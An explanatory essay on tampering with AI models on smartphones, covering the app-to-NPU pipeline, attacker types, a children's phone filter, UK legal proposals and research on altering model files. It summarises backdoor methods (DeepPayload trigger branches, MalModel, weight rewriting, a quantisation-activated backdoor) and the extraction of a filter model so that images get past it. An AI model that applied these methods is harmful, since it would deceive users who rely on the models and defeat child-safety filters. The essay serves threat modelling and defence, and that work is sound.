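# Protecting AI models on smartphones from tampering: hardware embedding, restricted kernel access and the threat model

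## How an AI model runs on a phone, and the claim that it is protected

An on-device AI model is a neural network that a phone stores and runs without sending the user's data to a server. Phones have long used small ones to recognise faces or sharpen photographs, and newer phones also carry language models. On Android 14 and later, a background service named AICore can run Gemini Nano, a Google model designed for mobile devices. Google's *About Android AICore* lists scam detection, translation and suggested replies among its uses. Apple builds a language model into its operating systems and lets other companies' apps use it, according to Fox News' *Is Apple Intelligence on your iPhone really secure?* Samsung promises "Secure, on-device AI" at the start of *How can the S25 series ensure 360º security to protect AI-driven features* (2025), a support page for the Galaxy S25 phones.

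People often claim that outsiders can hardly modify or attack an AI model on a phone, because the model is part of the phone's main chip and the maker keeps the kernel code around it closed. Whether this is true depends on how its terms are defined and where the model is physically located while it runs.

### The hardware and the model file

A phone's processor, graphics unit, AI accelerator and security hardware are all on a single chip, called a system-on-chip (SoC). The accelerator, or neural processing unit (NPU), mostly multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers, which it does quickly and with little energy. In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) found in tests on a Mac chip that Apple's NPU was about 3.8 times as fast as the chip's graphics unit on a typical image-processing operation, and about nine times as energy-efficient.

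An AI model consists of a structure, which sets the operations and their order, and weights, the learned numbers those operations use. Both are stored in a file on the phone. To run the model, the phone copies them into main memory, which the processor, the graphics unit and the neural processing unit (NPU) share.

### One photograph, from the app to the chip and back

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone AI and defences against them, uses the example of an app that examines a photograph of a mole for signs of melanoma.

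The app takes the picture through the operating system's camera interface, shrinks it to the model's input size and rescales the pixel values. The result is a tensor, an array of numbers in a fixed shape. This is ordinary app code, which runs at the lowest privilege level of an Arm processor, exception level 0 (EL0). Code at EL0 can access only its own memory and needs the operating system for everything else.

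The app also needs the model file. Common formats are .tflite for Google's LiteRT, .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML and .pte for ExecuTorch. The file contains the model's structure and weights, describes its input and output, and may include the labels that turn output numbers into words. Developers often quantise the weights first, storing each in fewer bits, so that the file fits on a phone.

LiteRT and Core ML are runtimes, software that loads a model file and sends its operations to the hardware. According to documentation from Qualcomm, which designs the Snapdragon chips in many Android phones, LiteRT loads the file, parses it to find the operations, hands them to a delegate and saves the results in buffers, which are reserved stretches of memory. A delegate connects the runtime to a particular accelerator, and chip makers supply their own, according to Google's *LiteRT delegate for NPUs*.

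Google's *Hardware acceleration with LiteRT Next* presents a newer design in which a compiler first fits the model to a specific chip. When several units can run an operation, the NPU has priority, followed by the graphics unit and then the processor. According to Google's *Unlocking Peak Performance on Qualcomm NPU with LiteRT*, developers can compile the model before they ship it or have the phone compile it. If the phone compiles it, the phone ends up with both the file that the developer shipped and the program that the compiler made from it.

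The runtime, like the app, runs at EL0, where code cannot operate the NPU directly. It relies on a driver, the code that controls a particular device. Drivers usually belong to the OS kernel, the most privileged part of the main operating system, which runs at EL1 and controls memory, files and devices. Android's kernel is Linux, which has some 40 million lines of code according to *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a design for running language models out of the operating system's reach. An Arm processor has two levels above EL1: EL2 for a hypervisor, which manages virtual machines, and EL3 for the monitor code that switches between the main operating system and a hardware-isolated area. Processing the photograph normally involves neither, because the main operating system controls the NPU in phones on the market, as Wu and colleagues note.

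On Qualcomm chips, a program on the main processor calls functions on the NPU through FastRPC. *Tandem* (2026), a study of AI agents on phone NPUs, describes how the open-source program llama.cpp uses FastRPC to load a library of NPU operations, map memory buffers that both processors can use, and submit operations in batches. Sharing memory saves the time needed to copy tensors between the processors. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) reports an implementation in which a thread on the NPU keeps checking the shared memory for new requests. The OS kernel sets up this channel but does not have to handle every request sent through it.

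The NPU runs its own software, called firmware. *M100* (2026) describes a car chip in which the runtime and the driver run on Arm cores, while firmware on the NPU's own cores generates the final instructions for the compute units. Bryngelson found that the firmware on Apple's NPU is a small real-time operating system.

The Hexagon NPU in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite has 8 MB of fast local memory, according to *Tandem*. Wu and colleagues report that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model of moderate size, need 7.5 GB even at 8 bits each, which is nearly a thousand times as much. The NPU has to fetch the weights of such large models from main memory block by block, although an image classifier can be far smaller. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) describes how one block arrives while the NPU works on another. The full set of weights therefore stays in main memory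 while the model runs, and the SoC holds only the part in use.

When the last operation ends, the NPU writes a short row of numbers to the shared buffer. The runtime passes them to the app, which looks up the label with the highest score and displays it.

An app that uses Gemini Nano doesn't hold the model file. It sends its request to AICore, which screens the input, runs the model and screens the output, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. AICore also obtains new versions of the model, and the phone keeps the old version beside the new one for up to three days after an update. A model that comes with the phone in this way is a large file that the system replaces from time to time.

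### What "kernel" and "private" can mean

Engineers use "kernel" for two unrelated things. The OS kernel is the privileged core of the operating system. A compute kernel is a small program that carries out one neural-network operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a processor or an NPU. Huang and colleagues mean compute kernels when they list "CPU kernels" among the places where a runtime can send its work. Wu and colleagues are referring to the OS kernel when they describe attackers with "kernel privileges".

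Outsiders also write compute kernels, and not only for AI. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues at Hanoi University of Science and Technology wrote kernels for part of an encryption scheme and ran them on the Hexagon processor of a Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 development kit (*Implementation and Optimization of HQC Decoding on NPU-Integrated Devices*, 2026).

"Keeping the kernel private" can mean that a company closes off the OS kernel and its drivers, or that it withholds the source code of the compute kernels that make its NPU fast. Only the OS kernel controls which programs may access which memory. Keeping a multiplication routine secret hides how the chip does its arithmetic but doesn't change those permissions.

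"Private" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that outsiders cannot read the code, or that they cannot enter or change it, and code can have either property without the other. Android's operating-system code is largely open. Google (2024) points out on its security blog that anyone can check that code against a public log to confirm that nobody has tampered with it. In this case, the maker's protection against change does not depend on secrecy.

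*ANEForge* (2026), a software package for programming Apple's Neural Engine, describes Core ML as the only sanctioned route to the engine, with a stack of undocumented Apple frameworks underneath. Yet Bryngelson sent work to the engine from an ordinary user process, below Core ML and without special permission for the operations that the compiler accepts. He tested this on two of Apple's M-series chips but got the details of the iPhone's chips from decompiled code, so the result on an iPhone is an inference. He also warns that system updates break this route. Sending work to the engine does not amount to controlling it, since *ANEForge* notes that Apple's own background service compiles and signs the work whichever route a program takes.

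AICore is an example of restricted entry. Google isolates the service from most other software packages and changes the list of exceptions only through a full system update. This rule controls which packages can connect to AICore and doesn't depend on keeping the service's code secret.

### The claim as an argument

Several companies each make part of the claim that the model is protected. Google (2024) says on its blog for Android developers that AICore ensures the model's "safe execution". Qualcomm writes in *Built for Generative AI at the Edge* that encrypting the model "helps protect LLMs from jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its limits. Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, wants attacks to cost more than they bring in, and wants developers to avoid bugs that would let someone hijack the "intended outcomes" of an AI app. In *Protecting On-Device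 AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) review 71 studies and give a more general reason for optimism, which is that running a model locally reduces its exposure to attacks over the network and narrows the targets to the device itself.

Some of the makers' promises concern the user's data more than the model. Samsung uses "secure" to refer to personal data that the phone processes without a server. In October 2026 Google introduced AISeal, which keeps personal data in a protected virtual machine, an area of memory that the main operating system cannot read or write. Ang and Jiang (2026) say in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* that this design protects the data even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system, but that running models inside the virtual machine depends on a future link with AICore. This privacy is valuable, but a model that someone has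 altered can still process data that never leave the phone.

For the model itself, the claim needs four premises:

1. Nobody without authority can change the stored model.
2. Attackers cannot take control of the OS kernel or the accelerator, because the phone restricts access to them and outsiders do not know their code.
3. The hardware underneath works as designed.
4. An unmodified model behaves as intended.

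If all four hold, users can rely on the phone's AI.

Premise 1 rules out an attacker who edits or replaces the model file before the runtime loads it. For a model that is part of the system software, this premise relies mainly on verified boot, a chain of signature checks that lets only approved system software start.

Once the weights are in main memory, a check on the stored file cannot detect changes to them, so the argument depends on premise 2. An attacker with the powers of the OS kernel could overwrite the weights in memory, send the NPU different work or replace the answer in the shared buffer. Premise 2 rules this out on the grounds that outsiders cannot get in and do not know the code, which correspond to the two senses of "private". Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

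Signature checks and access rules both depend on the phone's circuits working correctly, which software can't ensure. A mistake in the chip's first boot code, a memory cell that changes value without a write, or a person with laboratory equipment and physical access to the phone would undermine them. Premise 3 excludes all three cases.

A model can also give wrong answers when nobody has tampered with it or the phone. Someone may craft a photograph to mislead the classifier, or the model may have acquired a fault in training, before the maker signed the file. Premise 4 rules out both problems. Without it, the argument cannot get from "this is the model that the maker shipped" to "its answers are sound".

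Engineers can accept some of the four premises without accepting the others. Wu and colleagues assume that secure boot starts a sound OS kernel and that the isolated part of the processor can be trusted, and they do not consider physical attacks. They also assume that an attacker may take over the OS kernel after the phone has started. They therefore keep premise 3 but give up premise 2, so their design moves the model to a place that the OS kernel cannot reach.

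## What counts as tampering, and who could do it

Premise 1 of the argument is about people who change the stored model "without authority", and premise 2 is about attackers who take control of the OS kernel or the accelerator. Engineers can't test either premise until they know who has authority over the phone and who counts as an attacker. The phone's maker, an app's developer and the person who bought the phone may disagree about both.

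### Tampering and other attacks

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, its code or its execution that makes the model behave differently from the version the company shipped. An attacker could tamper with the app that examines moles by editing the weights in the model file, by changing the code that rescales the photograph, or by overwriting the final scores in memory before the app reads them. In each case the patient gets a wrong answer from a good photograph, but only the first attack changes the weights.

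Extraction copies a model's weights or structure off the phone without permission and leaves the model working as before. An adversarial input, such as the crafted photograph that premise 4 rules out, misleads an unaltered model. Denial of service stops the model from answering or makes it too slow to be useful.

Huang and colleagues also count a misleading photograph as a failure of integrity, because they include the model's inputs among the things that nobody should alter. They classify work by Sang and colleagues, who repackaged real Android apps with added code that distorted the resizing, rotation or colour scaling of each image, as an adversarial attack. But it was tampering under the definition above, because it changed the app's code, even though the model file stayed intact. The distinction is useful in practice because a signature check on the app can reveal the added code but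 can't reveal a misleading photograph.

Security engineers describe the damage from an attack in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody has read the model without permission, integrity means that nobody has changed it without permission, and availability means that it works when the user needs it. Huang and colleagues count acceptable speed, energy use and memory use as part of availability.

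A model can lose one of these properties and keep the others. If the developer of the mole app ships the model file unencrypted, anyone who downloads the app can copy it. The model is then no longer confidential, but patients' phones still hold the right model and the diagnoses are as good as before. If the developer encrypts the file, an attacker with access to a patient's phone could still replace it with an older encrypted version that misses some melanomas. If the app accepts the old file, the model has lost its integrity, even though the attacker never read the weights.

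For some models, stopping them from running does as much harm as changing their weights. Someone who wants to get past a filter that blocks harmful images may only need to crash it, because the images may then appear unless the designers made the phone block everything when the filter returns no result. A crash in the mole app is less harmful because the patient notices and can see a doctor.

### What each attacker controls

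The table sorts attackers by what they control. The cases are illustrations.

| Attacker | Goal | Access needed | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who controls only inputs | A wrong answer from an unmodified model | A way to put a picture, sound or text in front of the model | A scammer rewords a message until a scam detector passes it |
| The author of an ordinary app | To copy another app's model, or to deceive the app's own users | An installation that the user agrees to | A copy of a popular app from an unofficial store contains an altered model |
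| Someone who controls the OS kernel | To change the weights, the NPU's work or the answer while the model runs | A flaw that gives full control of the main operating system | Spyware suppresses a warning before the user sees it |
| The phone's owner | To remove a restriction or copy a model | The phone, its passcode and plenty of time | A competitor buys a phone to copy the model in a rival's app |
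| Someone holding another person's phone | To install altered software, or to measure the chip | Minutes or days with the phone, often without the passcode | A dishonest repairer returns a phone with changed software |
| The supplier of the model or the chip | Hidden behaviour on every phone sold | A place in training, design or manufacture | A model from a public collection responds to a secret trigger |

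An ordinary app cannot directly change another app's model because it is confined to its own memory, but it may be able to collect information about the model through the processor they share. Huang and colleagues describe DeepCache, an attack in which Liu and colleagues observed how a running model used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. They used these observations to infer the model's operations, the settings of those operations and some of the model's weights. The attack extracted information but left the model on the phone working unchanged.

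Control of the OS kernel is a much larger step, but phone companies plan for it. *It's TEEtime* (Groschupp, Kuhne and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for a new phone architecture, says that both phone makers and operating-system vendors expect someone to compromise the main operating system eventually, because it is so large.

Someone holding the phone can collect evidence that is unavailable to software. Huang and colleagues report that, without putting malicious code on the phone, Liu and Wang recorded the power it drew while running known models, trained a predictor on the recordings, and used it to infer the structure of an unknown model. The method needs a power monitor, so it is more plausible in a laboratory than on a stolen phone that the thief wants to sell.

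Suppliers act before anyone signs the software, so their changes pass later signature checks. Ma and colleagues, whose work is also covered in the survey by Huang and colleagues, hid a backdoor in a model, meaning a response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The backdoor lay dormant while the weights were at full precision, so a developer who tested the model on arrival would find nothing wrong. It became active when the developer quantised the model to 8 bits in the ordinary way, with standard tools. For the developer, this is tampering by the supplier, but the phone's user receives exactly what the developer shipped, so for that user the problem belongs under premise 4.

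The phone's maker has even more access. Groschupp and colleagues point out that phone makers run their own code at a higher privilege level than the operating system, where it can read the user's data. Operating-system vendors have to trust this code, but because it may have flaws, they would like to protect some of their work from it, including predictions by proprietary machine-learning models.

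Huang and colleagues classify attackers more coarsely, by where in the process the attack occurs. An input-level adversary controls the data the model receives. A model-level adversary can read or alter the stored model. An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the phone while it loads and runs the model. Someone who controls the OS kernel can do all three.

All the execution-level attacks in their classification copy a model or infer its structure, and none changes a model while it runs. Researchers may have had little reason to try this, since editing a model's file is easier than editing the model in memory and the change lasts longer.

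### The owner as victim and the owner as adversary

Huang and colleagues also judge how practical each kind of attack is. Model-level attacks are often practical because the attacker can install the app on their own phone and take it apart. Execution-level attacks are practical on a phone that the attacker has instrumented by adding code that records or changes what a program does as it runs. They are much harder on another person's phone, because the attacker has to get in first and may then face hardware isolation. Huang and colleagues also consider control of another user's inputs a strong assumption, since people normally choose what they photograph or type. This is right for the mole app but less convincing for a scam detector, because the scammer writes the messages the model judges.

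Tampering with one's own phone is a different problem from tampering with somebody else's. When the owner is the victim, the owner and the maker both want to prevent the tampering. The owner installs updates, sets a passcode and can report odd behaviour, and the attacker has to come from outside. When the owner is the attacker, the maker or developer wants to stop someone who holds the phone, knows the passcode, can keep trying for months and can buy a second phone to practise on. If one owner succeeds and publishes the method, owners with no technical skill may be able to follow it.

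An experiment on a phone that the researchers control shows fairly directly what a hostile owner could do, but it is incomplete evidence of what could happen to a victim. Huang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes the model out of an app that recognises traffic signs, adds a backdoor, puts the model back and then marks real signs with the trigger. The attacker can do everything up to the marking at home. But to endanger a particular driver, the attacker must also get the altered app onto that driver's phone.

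Developers who encrypt their models often do so to protect them from a hostile phone owner. A competitor, for example, can install the app like any customer, and the app has to decrypt the model on the competitor's phone before running it. Other customers may gain little from the secrecy, because they care more about whether their phones are running the right model.

Verified boot stops a thief from returning a phone with altered system software, but a maker can also use it to stop the owner from choosing different software. Groschupp and colleagues argue that current phones favour the companies in such conflicts, since users have to trust both the operating-system vendor and the maker. Their alternative, TEEtime, divides a phone into isolated domains. An owner can run sensitive apps beside Android without giving Android access to them, but gains no power over Android by doing so. They ran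 a prototype on a simulator of Arm hardware, and the design still requires everyone to trust the phone's hardware and firmware.

### The HMD Fuse, a phone that resists its user

The HMD Fuse is a children's smartphone from HMD, a Finnish company best known for Nokia phones. It carries HarmBlock, an AI filter from the British company SafeToNet that blocks nude images. Parents buy the phone for their children, so the filter has to keep working even if the child carrying it tries to disable it.

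HMD's *How does the HarmBlock AI function?* lists separate blocks for the camera, the screen, websites and files. The screen block examines the picture that the phone is about to display, so it doesn't matter which app the picture came from or whether it arrived encrypted. The website block depends more on the network, and HMD forbids third-party VPNs (services that reroute a phone's internet traffic) while it is on.

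HMD's *Can the HarmBlock AI be removed or circumvented?* states that users cannot uninstall the HarmBlock filter because it is part of the operating system, and that they cannot bypass it with a VPN. Richard Pursey, SafeToNet's founder, went further at the launch, saying in TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* that the filter "can't be removed, tricked, or worked around".

"Tricked" is the easiest of these words to check, and the companies' own figures contradict it. SafeToNet's *How HarmBlock Works* (July 2026) gives a true positive rate of 92.78% on the company's own benchmark, so the filter missed about seven in every hundred images it should have caught. It also wrongly flagged about one harmless image in 185. HMD's *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?* gives an accuracy of "up to 95%" in SafeToNet's tests with mobile users and adds that no AI model is perfect. These errors occurred on ordinary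 test images, and somebody who searched for images that the filter misses would probably get past it more often. SafeToNet treats this as a real risk. Its engineers tested whether cropping, overlays or recolouring weaken the filter, and they limit the release of confidence scores because these could help an attacker find images that it misses.

SafeToNet's engineers are also more cautious than its founder about tampering, describing controls "designed to reduce" unauthorised extraction and modification. HMD's answer about removal covers uninstalling and VPNs, which an ordinary user or app might try. It doesn't mention attackers who replace the operating system or gain control of its kernel. Such attackers could defeat a filter that relies on the operating system for protection.

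HMD also lets parents turn the filter off from an app on their own phone. The Independent's *I've found the perfect first phone for kids* notes that this relies on the parent's phone having a password or face recognition. A child who knows the parent's passcode could switch the filter off without a technical attack, and the Fuse would have no obvious way to detect that it wasn't the parent. The protection therefore depends on a second phone, which may be from another maker.

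Independent evidence about the filter is limited. TechRadar's reporter tried it at the launch event and found that it acted within seconds. The Independent's reviewer used the phone for almost three weeks and repeated the claim that even the most technically skilled child can't bypass the filter, but didn't describe trying to bypass it. In *The evangelicals who want to control kids' mobile phones*, the journalist Matt Muir found nothing to suggest that SafeToNet had let independent researchers test whether the filter works.

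SafeToNet has since described an evaluation with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material. The company says the filter flagged the whole sample as harmful at its most protective setting, and further processing identified about 80% as abuse material. The evaluation tested recognition and provides no evidence on whether a child could disable the filter. In its *Other Frequently Asked Questions*, SafeToNet agrees that outsiders should assess all such products, including its own. No independent test of removal appears to be public, so the claim that nobody can remove HarmBlock rests on the vendors' word.

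### "Tamper-proof" software in British proposals

Members of the UK Parliament have tried to turn this kind of claim into a legal duty. UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2025), an official list of amendments from October 2025, contains a clause by Lord Nash, a Conservative member of the House of Lords. The clause would have required every smartphone and tablet supplied for use in the UK to have "tamper-proof system software which is highly effective" at preventing people from recording, sending or viewing child sexual abuse material. On 2 March 2026, Lord Nash proposed the same wording for another bill, adding that the software must not send data off the device or identify its user. He withdrew this second amendment after a minister promised further work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record.

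Neither text defines "tamper-proof". In the debate Lord Nash gave targets for accuracy (99%) and false positives (under 1%), which a laboratory could measure. A test of tamper resistance would also have to specify the attacker. The clause covered adults' phones, and an adult owner who seeks out abuse material has full physical control of the phone and a strong motive to tamper with it. A filter that stops a ten-year-old with an ordinary app could fail against this person, and without a definition a court would have to decide whether the filter had been tamper-proof.

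The government has since made its own commitment in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, delivered to Parliament on 8 September 2026. The minister promised a law that will require major technology platforms to build in device-level protections for children, but said the government would reconsider the need for it if companies acted first. She did not call for tamper-proof software. The accompanying announcement, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, describes protection "built into the device and switched on by default", which companies may lift once they have established that the user is an adult. Because an adult could turn the protection off legitimately, the adversary in this plan is mainly a child, or someone who helps a child pass as an adult.

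According to LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain*, Lord Nash and the former minister Jess Phillips have urged the government to extend blocking of abuse material to every device sold in the country. The threat model would then again have to include adult owners who try to defeat the blocking on their own devices.

### Three hard cases

The definition of tampering contains the word "unauthorised", and some ordinary events show how much depends on it.

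Replacing a phone's operating system with GrapheneOS, a variant of Android, removes the maker's system software and any AI model that was part of it. If an adult does this to a phone they own outright, the change is authorized and has no victim. If a child does it to an HMD Fuse, the parent and HMD would both call it tampering, although the technical steps could be identical. A signature check can detect the new system in both cases, but it can't determine whether the person had the right to install it.

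AICore can replace a model without asking the user, and the new version may give different answers. The maker has signed it, so every check passes, and by the usual definition there has been no tampering. Yet a clinic that tested an app with the old model may now be relying on one it has never tested. An attacker who stole the maker's signing key could deliver a harmful model the same way. Signature checks establish that someone used the right key, so they protect the user only if the key's holder is honest and careful.

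Google publishes Gemma models that people can download and run on their phones. A user can fine-tune a copy, which means training it a little further on new examples. This changes the model's weights and behaviour, possibly including its refusals of harmful requests, but fine-tuning for private use isn't tampering unless the licence forbids it. Secretly replacing the original model on another person's phone with the altered copy is tampering. Buying a phone doesn't by itself give the buyer the same freedom with the models built into it. Google may regard a change to Gemini Nano's weights as unauthorised even when the phone's owner makes it, while the owner may see it as a repair.

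## How a stored model can be altered

Premise 1 is that nobody can change the stored model without authorization. In 2021, researchers showed that this is often false for models that developers ship inside ordinary apps, if the attacker controls the phone. It is less clear how much this endangers anyone other than the attacker.

### A file of numbers

A careless change to program code usually makes the app crash, but a change to a model file is less likely to, because the file consists mostly of numbers that the runtime multiplies and adds whatever their values are.

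The file formats are also public. Google publishes the source code of LiteRT, Meta publishes that of ExecuTorch, and Apple publishes the specification of its Core ML format, though not the runtime's source code. A programmer can therefore write software that reads a model file, changes it and saves it in a form the runtime accepts. The file is often easy to find as well. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) unpacked Android apps and recognised the models by their standard file names.

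Attackers can sometimes also reach models in system software. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) demonstrates how an attacker can extract the model from SafetyCore, an Android system service that detects sensitive images, and get images past the detection.

*Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) proposes replacing the model file with program code. Its tool, CustomDLCoder, converts the model so that developers can protect it with the methods they already use for other software.

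### Changing one number

Suppose the mole app used a very simple model. It measures two things in each photograph on a scale from 0 to 1: how irregular the mole's outline is (x₁) and how much its colour varies (x₂). It then computes a score:

s = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3

The app reports the mole as suspicious if the score is above zero, and as harmless otherwise. The file contains three learned numbers: 4, 3 and −3. The last one, called a bias, determines how much evidence the model needs before it reports a mole as suspicious.

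The table shows what happens to three moles when an attacker changes only the bias.

| Mole | x₁ | x₂ | Bias −3 (original) | Bias −4 | Bias −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.3, suspicious | 1.3, suspicious | −0.7, harmless |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8, suspicious | −0.2, harmless | −2.2, harmless |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.3, harmless | −2.3, harmless | −4.3, harmless |

With a bias of −4, the model misses the borderline mole B but classifies A and C as before. With a bias of −6, it also misses A. With a bias of −8, it could never classify a mole as suspicious, because the first two terms add up to 7 at most.

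The runtime would load each of these files normally. It needs the right number of values in the right places, and −4 takes up as much space as −3, so the file size stays the same. The runtime can't check that −3 is the correct value, because that depends on the photographs the developer used in training, which aren't on the phone.

A change like this is easy to make but fairly easy to notice, because a developer who tested the altered model on photographs of known melanomas would see that it misses more of them. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model's answers to ordinary inputs stay correct. Researchers have put backdoors into finished models by adding a branch to the structure and by rewriting selected weights.

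### Adding a branch

A model's structure is a computation graph, which records how the result of each operation feeds into the next. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) added a second path from input to output, parallel to the original model, without changing the original weights. A small neural network on the new path checks for a trigger, such as a particular sign in the camera's view. The model returns an answer the attacker chose in advance if the trigger is present, and its ordinary answer otherwise.

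Earlier backdoor methods either corrupted the training data before the model shipped or retrained the model afterwards. Li and colleagues needed neither the training data nor any retraining of the original model. They assumed only that the attacker could extract the compiled model from the app and replace it with a changed version.

To test the trigger, 30 people took photographs indoors, outdoors and of other people, with and without trigger objects. When the trigger was a warning icon on a phone screen, the added network classified 93.5% of the photographs correctly and recognised the icon in 89.3% of those that contained it. It recognised a handwritten letter T in only 58.1% of the photographs that contained one. The 93.5% success rate in the paper's summary is the result for the best of three triggers.

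The branch had little effect on ordinary use. In five standard image classifiers, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because the added network sometimes detected a trigger that wasn't there. The branch added less than 2 milliseconds of delay, though this was measured on a server, not a phone.

Li and colleagues then collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained models for TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite, the earlier name of LiteRT. Their automatic tool put a backdoor into 54 of these apps (46.6%). They counted an attack as successful if the app ran without crashing, which is a lower standard than fooling a user. The 54 apps included one for detecting skin cancer and a parental control app with more than 500,000 downloads. In a face recognition app, the altered model identified a person holding the trigger as somebody else. A thief could hold up the trigger to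 pass the app's face check.

In *MalModel*, Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a malicious program among a model's weights and used a similar branch to detect the trigger. When the trigger appears, the app extracts and runs the program, while the model still gives its ordinary answer. The attacker also has to change the app's code, because the model's own operations can't start a program. *MalModel* is therefore weaker evidence about corrupted answers than *DeepPayload*, but it shows how much foreign data a model file can hold without visible damage.

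The researchers tried hiding seven malicious programs in seven image classifiers. A 2.09 MB program lowered the accuracy of SqueezeNet, a compact 4.73 MB model, from 55.2% to 54.85%, and a 3.16 MB program reduced it to below 1%. The three largest models lost no accuracy even with a 9.63 MB program. None of the antivirus engines on the file-scanning service VirusTotal flagged any of the altered apps.

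Hua and colleagues succeeded with 24 of 58 apps, or 41%. In 18 of the 34 failures, the model had several inputs or outputs and the tool couldn't determine where to put the branch. In another seven, it couldn't read the model, because the developer had encrypted the file or used an unusual format.

The drop from 46.6% to 41% doesn't show that apps became safer, because the two studies used different tools and selected apps differently, and their samples may overlap. Both papers start from exactly 43,507 Google Play apps, although Hua and colleagues date their collection to January 2023, two years after *DeepPayload* appeared. Hua and colleagues repeated the 41% figure in a 2026 journal version. Both collections predate Android 14, so the success rates are weak evidence about the models that AICore now manages.

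### Rewriting selected weights

Someone who compares the altered model's structure with the original can see an added branch, and Li and colleagues suggest that auditors scan models for suspicious structures. An attacker who changes only the weights leaves the structure intact but has to find out which of several million numbers to change.

A gradient measures how much a result changes when one number in the model changes slightly, which helps an attacker choose which number to alter. In the simple mole classifier, raising the bias by 1 raises every score by 1. Raising the weight of 4 by 1 raises mole A's score by 0.8 but mole C's by only 0.2. An attacker who wanted to affect A much more than C would therefore change the weight. In a large network, each weight affects the result through many later operations, so engineers use training software to compute the gradients.

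*Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) criticises earlier weight-rewriting attacks for relying heavily on gradients, which an attacker may not have. Models on phones usually come in a format that can be run but not used to compute gradients. Huang and Chen noted in 2022 that Google's official tool for converting TensorFlow Lite models back into a trainable form was obsolete.

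Huang and colleagues argue that altering a stored model is still difficult, because an attacker must find, without gradients, the few weights that control a particular behaviour, and must avoid damaging the model's ordinary answers. They also doubt that attackers can easily add a backdoor to a finished model without making a visible change.

But later work has made this obstacle smaller. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues automatically converted 92.6% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models into a form that supports gradients. They used the converted models to craft misleading inputs, but an attacker could also use the gradients to choose which weights to change. Huang and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues did something similar in 2025, reconstructing models from Android apps in trainable form and adjusting the weights to add a backdoor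 without changing the structure.

TYPHON, an attack that Huang, Yuan and colleagues published in 2026, alters a model without training. It makes a writable copy of the model and calculates new values for selected weights. The attacker needs access to the model file but not control of the inputs. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON as the first practical attack of its kind on phone models, and write that it can reduce accuracy or add a backdoor while the model still works well on ordinary inputs. Its practicality needs independent confirmation, because their survey gives no sample size, success rate or loss of accuracy for TYPHON, and the same researcher led both projects.

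*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites weights in finished models to add a watermark, a hidden pattern of answers that lets a developer prove ownership of a stolen copy. It succeeded with 327 of 403 Google Play apps, or 81.14%. Without labelled data, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by as much as 12.76%, so rewriting weights can be much more noticeable than adding a branch. Still, the result shows that other software can rewrite a model file even if the phone's runtime treats the model as "read-only".

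Nearly all this research concerns image classifiers, and such hidden changes are largely untested in the language models that phones now carry. The lack of gradients does not prevent such changes to Gemma and other models whose weights are public, however, because anyone can train a copy on a computer.

### Getting the altered model onto a phone

To harm someone else, an attacker has to get the altered model onto that person's phone, which Android makes difficult when the model is part of an app's package. Developers sign the whole package, including the model file. An attacker who changes the model can't reproduce the developer's signature and has to sign the package with another key. Android won't install that package as an update to the genuine app, so the victim would have to install it as a new app, for example from an unofficial store.

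Huang and colleagues consider repackaging impractical and detectable once an app is already on people's phones. Their objection is to attacks that add malicious code to an app, but it applies equally to repackaging an app with an altered model. This is a good reason not to treat the 54 successes in *DeepPayload* as practical attacks on strangers' phones.

The objection doesn't apply when the attacker already has the phone. For example, a teenager can try to weaken a parental control app on their own phone by replacing it with an altered copy. The teenager doesn't need a trigger, because a simple change that makes the filter miss most images would be enough.

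An attacker may also be able to replace a model without repackaging the app. Li and colleagues note that some apps download their models after installation, and some keep them in storage that other apps can reach. If such an app doesn't check what it loads, an attacker who controls the network connection, or a malicious app on the same phone, could substitute another model. The researchers didn't test these attacks because such attacks are hard to study in large numbers of apps. Their success rate could therefore be too low for apps that load models in these ways, even though it overstates the danger from repackaging.

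### Checks inside the app

Some developers build apps that check themselves for changes. In the *DeepPayload* study, 34 of the 116 apps resisted the attack because they had protection against repackaging. For instance, an app can compare the signature on its own package with the developer's and stop if they differ. Li and colleagues considered repackaging protection the only defence in the sample that was effective against their method.

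*MMGuard* (Hua, Li and Wang, 2021) ties the model to its app. It changes the model so that it gives correct answers only with a key, which the app derives partly from its signature. If a thief copies the model into another app, that app derives the wrong key and the model's answers are useless. When the genuine app starts, it also computes a hash of the model, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. If the hash doesn't match the expected value, the app doesn't run the model. In the simple mole classifier, the change from −3 to −4 would change the hash, so the app would stop before misjudging mole B.

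According to Huang and colleagues, MMGuard worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and failed on the others mainly because it didn't support their models or operations. It increased model initialisation time by 50–69%, or 449 milliseconds on average. A patient would hardly notice an extra half second when opening the mole app, but the delay could matter in an app that loads models often.

Few other defences address altered models. MMGuard is the only one that Huang and colleagues list against backdoors and rewritten weights, and they list most of the others only against theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the studies they reviewed, where about a quarter of the attack papers dealt with intellectual property theft, compared with half of the proposed defences.

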